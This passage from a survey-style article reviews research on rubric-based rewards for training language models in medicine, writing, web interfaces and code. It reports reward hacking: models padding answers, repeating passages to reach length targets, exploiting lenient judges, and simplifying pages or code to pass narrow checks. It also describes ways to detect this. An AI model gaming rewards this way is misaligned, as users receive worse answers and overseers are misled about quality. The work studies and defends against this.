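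Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The table shows results on 1,000 conversations after training on 3,500 others. The table's rubric versions used the single score.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
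| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9 to 35.9 percent, and turning that answer into a rubric accounted for the rest. In the main experiments, which used about 20,000 questions in each field, rubrics produced relative gains over ratings without a rubric of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

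GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and scored the HealthBench answers in the main experiments, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the trained model learning which answers GPT-4o-mini gives high scores. The science test has an answer key, which makes its smaller gain more convincing.

### Nine criteria out of ten

Suppose a rubric for the clinic memo has ten criteria of equal weight, one of which requires the memo to recommend either renewing the lease or moving. Memo A meets the other nine criteria but makes no recommendation. Memo B makes a recommendation and meets six of the other criteria.

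If the reward is a simple sum, A earns 0.9 and B earns 0.7. If the recommendation is a required condition, like one of FrontierCode's blockers, A earns 0 and B still earns 0.7. When training compares only these two memos, it makes memos like A more likely under the sum and memos like B more likely under the required condition.

If the model makes a recommendation in only one memo out of 20, the chance that a group of eight memos contains no recommendation is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. Under the strict rule, every memo in such a group scores zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. A sum would still give the eight memos different scores, but the differences would come from the nine other criteria.

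Dropping the lesser criteria isn't a good solution either. When Gunjal and colleagues trained with only the essential ones, the HealthBench score was 34.9 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for full rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the lesser criteria but gives zero to an answer that fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. An answer that partly meets just one can still earn something, which gives the model a little more to learn from. *WebGen-R1* (2026) similarly gives zero to a website that fails a structural check or doesn't build. A model judges only the working sites, on their appearance and their fit with the user's intended style.

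### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A model can raise its rubric score without improving its answers if the judge makes mistakes or if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separated these two problems.

Three frontier models that played no part in training graded the same answers against the same rubrics to detect the judge's mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

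*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check every 20 training steps, with one stronger judge from another model family. A training judge that is lenient by a constant amount gives higher scores than the stronger judge, but the gap doesn't grow. A widening gap therefore suggests that the model is learning to get high scores from the training judge in particular.

A stronger judge doesn't fix a gap in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and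 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The rubrics may explain this pattern, since 90.2 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6 percent rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The evidence is correlational, though, and the judges may have marked long answers down partly for their length. The frontier models agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that check didn't test their overall preferences.

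A rubric of this kind can bring back the problem it was meant to fix, which is rewarding an answer piece by piece. Gunjal and colleagues wanted every criterion to be self-contained, so that a judge could check it in isolation. This makes judging easier, but even though the judge reads the whole answer, the sum has the same form as an average of passage scores, with criteria in place of passages.

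*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that simply adding up criterion scores treats the rubric as an unordered checklist and ignores how criteria depend on each other. For instance, explaining how to give a drug safely is of little use if the answer names the wrong drug. The paper's method maps these dependencies and adjusts each criterion's credit accordingly.

### The same criteria combined differently

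*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether adding up criteria is itself harmful. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

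| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rewritten group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

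After training on the sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text.

The researchers measured the incentive to write like this before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the summed reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

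Combining the same criteria differently recovered between a third and two-fifths of the lost appropriateness, while making the answers 42 percent shorter recovered almost none. Adding up separate scores for the criteria was therefore part of the problem. All-or-nothing credit may not explain the improvement, though, because giving each rewritten group of criteria partial credit worked about as well (36.3). So did giving the whole list a single score, which was also the better version in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In all the successful versions, no criterion earned credit on its own.

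Strictness had drawbacks in the version with one group for everything. In about two-thirds of its groups of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward, and it had the lowest coverage of the successful versions.

None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its level before training. The paper attributes the original model's high score to conservative answers that left most of the detailed criteria unmet. The scores for the rewritten groups are also still added together, so a longer answer can score higher. A model that imitated example answers for the same prompts reached 66.3 on appropriateness, and its coverage was about as high as with the best rubric reward. It lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, but good examples seem to have worked better than any of the rubric rewards for medical advice from a model this small.

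Physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, but a language model applied them. In writing tasks, training on the sum raised appropriateness by 16 points instead of lowering it, and two model judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that a model trained to write may work new material into a piece, while one trained on medical questions may tack it on.

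### Rewards for long writing

*LongWriter-Zero* trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of thousands of words without a rubric for each request. It scored each text on length, quality, and format, put the three scores on a common scale, and averaged them. The length score is 1 if a text falls within a suitable range and shrinks outside it, so a 1,350-word essay scores 0.5 if the minimum is 2,700 words. A reward model gives the quality score, and the format score penalizes repetition.

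The trained model did well in comparisons by GPT-4.1 and by three annotators with undergraduate degrees, but it also learned tricks. It began stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length, and inserted sophisticated words that added nothing. Writers had fooled e-rater with similarly disguised repetition in 2001. Better detection of repetition reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

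Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, used a separate rubric for each request. A language model proposed 15 to 20 qualities the piece should have, merged them into five to eight so that none counted twice, and described what each level of quality would look like. The writing model received the rubric along with the request. It first learned to imitate the best of several example texts and then trained on the rubric score, the sum of the points for each quality.

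Four experts rated the results without knowing which model had written them. On a scale up to 1, their average rating rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model (4 billion parameters) and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one (8 billion). *LongWriter-Zero*'s model, though several times larger, scored 0.684.

This is some of the best human evidence for rubrics in training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. On WritingBench, a benchmark scored by a model, imitation with rubrics raised the smaller model's score from 0.681 to 0.816, and training on the reward then raised it to 0.863. The reward accounted for about a quarter of the gain, and the experts didn't compare the stages. They also followed the same criteria and scoring rules as the model judges, so their ratings don't show whether they would have preferred the new texts without a checklist.

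### Interfaces and code

Rewarding only an interface's behavior can lead a model to neglect its appearance. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained with a judge that scored only interactive behavior. The model kept a few easily verified features and simplified the rest of the page, earning high rewards for worse-looking pages. The researchers added a second judge, which compares each page with a reference screenshot and lowers the reward if the new page looks clearly worse.

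In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) checked their criteria against designers' judgments before training on them. To enter the reward, a criterion had to rank at least 85 percent of test pairs as expert designers did, resist pages built to exploit it, and give stable results. Only six of ten rubric dimensions and seven of 16 automatic measurements, such as text contrast, passed. A page that fails to build or displays with errors gets zero, regardless of its other scores.

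The 4-billion-parameter model builds a page, receives a written report of how it displays, and revises it. In blind comparisons, expert designers chose the trained model's pages 60 percent of the time against the original model's, and 56.9 percent of the time against those of a version trained to write each page in one attempt. Most of the advantage depended on being able to inspect and revise a page during use, so it can't all be attributed to the reward. The trained model's designs for different briefs also became slightly more alike.

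Choubey and colleagues also guarded against exploitation of the reward during training. If the reward from model judges rises on a type of task while a score from experts or a separate judge stays flat, the system sets those tasks aside for a person to review.

The evidence on code is weaker. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality besides the one they targeted. Some models trained on a single automatic quality score learned to write trivial code. In Kadam's own experiments, fine-tuned models clearly beat the simple method of picking the best of several attempts on only one measure, the number of issues reported by the analysis tools involved in their training.

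Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore a project and then write a rubric for a patch. They used the rubrics to choose among finished patches, not to train a model. Choosing patches this way solved 54.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least 3.5 percentage points more than the other selection methods. But a task counted as solved if the patch passed the benchmark's tests, so the result doesn't show that maintainers would accept more of the patches.

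Human experts have confirmed improvements from two complete training systems, one for writing and one for interfaces. Model judges measured the gains and losses in the medical results, though physicians wrote many of the criteria.

### Intent that hasn't formed yet

All these methods assume that someone can write down what the work is for. A person who asks for "a personal essay about a hard lesson" may not know what tone they want until they have read a draft with the wrong one, in which case asking them to specify the tone beforehand doesn't help. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to help people work out what they want.

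Nobody can observe a real person's half-formed wishes, so the researchers built a simulated user. They started with a finished work, such as a story, and had a language model list the specific requirements the work meets. The model then made these requirements more and more general and arranged them as a tree. One branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat".

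The simulated user, also a language model, starts out aware of only its most general intents and can't ask for anything more specific. If the assistant asks "What kind of animal?", the user replies vaguely. If the assistant asks directly about a pet or writes a draft that has one, the user discovers that intent, and "cat" becomes available to discover next. After the assistant offers enough related options that don't quite match, an undiscovered intent becomes "emerging", which means the user can only hint at it, and then becomes discovered.

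The reward for each reply is

R = (number of newly discovered intents) − (penalty for length, at most 1)

A long reply therefore gets at least 1 if it reveals two intents, but can get −1 if it reveals none. This encourages the assistant to offer distinct options when the user is vague.

The researchers tested the method on creative writing, technical writing and simple drawings. The table shows the creative writing results for one model, Qwen3-8B, after five turns of conversation.

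| Version | Intents discovered | Specific intents met in the final text | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.2% | 30.4% | 3,410 |
| Original, with instructions to explore | 39.0% | 30.8% | 3,010 |
| Trained | 45.2% | 33.7% | 2,050 |

The percentages leave out some intents, such as those that no model discovered or satisfied. The trained model discovered more of what the user wanted with far less text, but its final drafts met only about a third of the specific intents. Training another model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't raise either percentage on technical writing, but it cut tokens by about 11 percent.

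In a separate study, 75 crowd workers wrote a story, poem or personal essay with the original model, the original with instructions, or a trained version that had not gone through the final training stage of the model in the table. Of those who used the trained version, 84 percent rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original and 72 percent for the original with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84 and 80 percent was one person. Users of the trained version were satisfied earlier in the conversation, and some felt that it had anticipated their ideas. Others found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it deleted an idea instead of adjusting it as asked.

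The simulated user also has a fixed goal, because its tree comes from a finished work. Its wishes become more specific but never change. Users genuinely changed their minds in only four of the 75 real conversations, so this may be a fair assumption for a short writing task. It seems less suitable for an app that someone designs over several months.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may also form their wishes from whatever the assistant offers. A satisfied user may have discovered what they wanted all along, or may have settled for one of three suggestions. Researchers can't tell which happened from ratings at the end of a session, but they might find out by asking the same people a week later to choose between their own piece and one that took a different direction.
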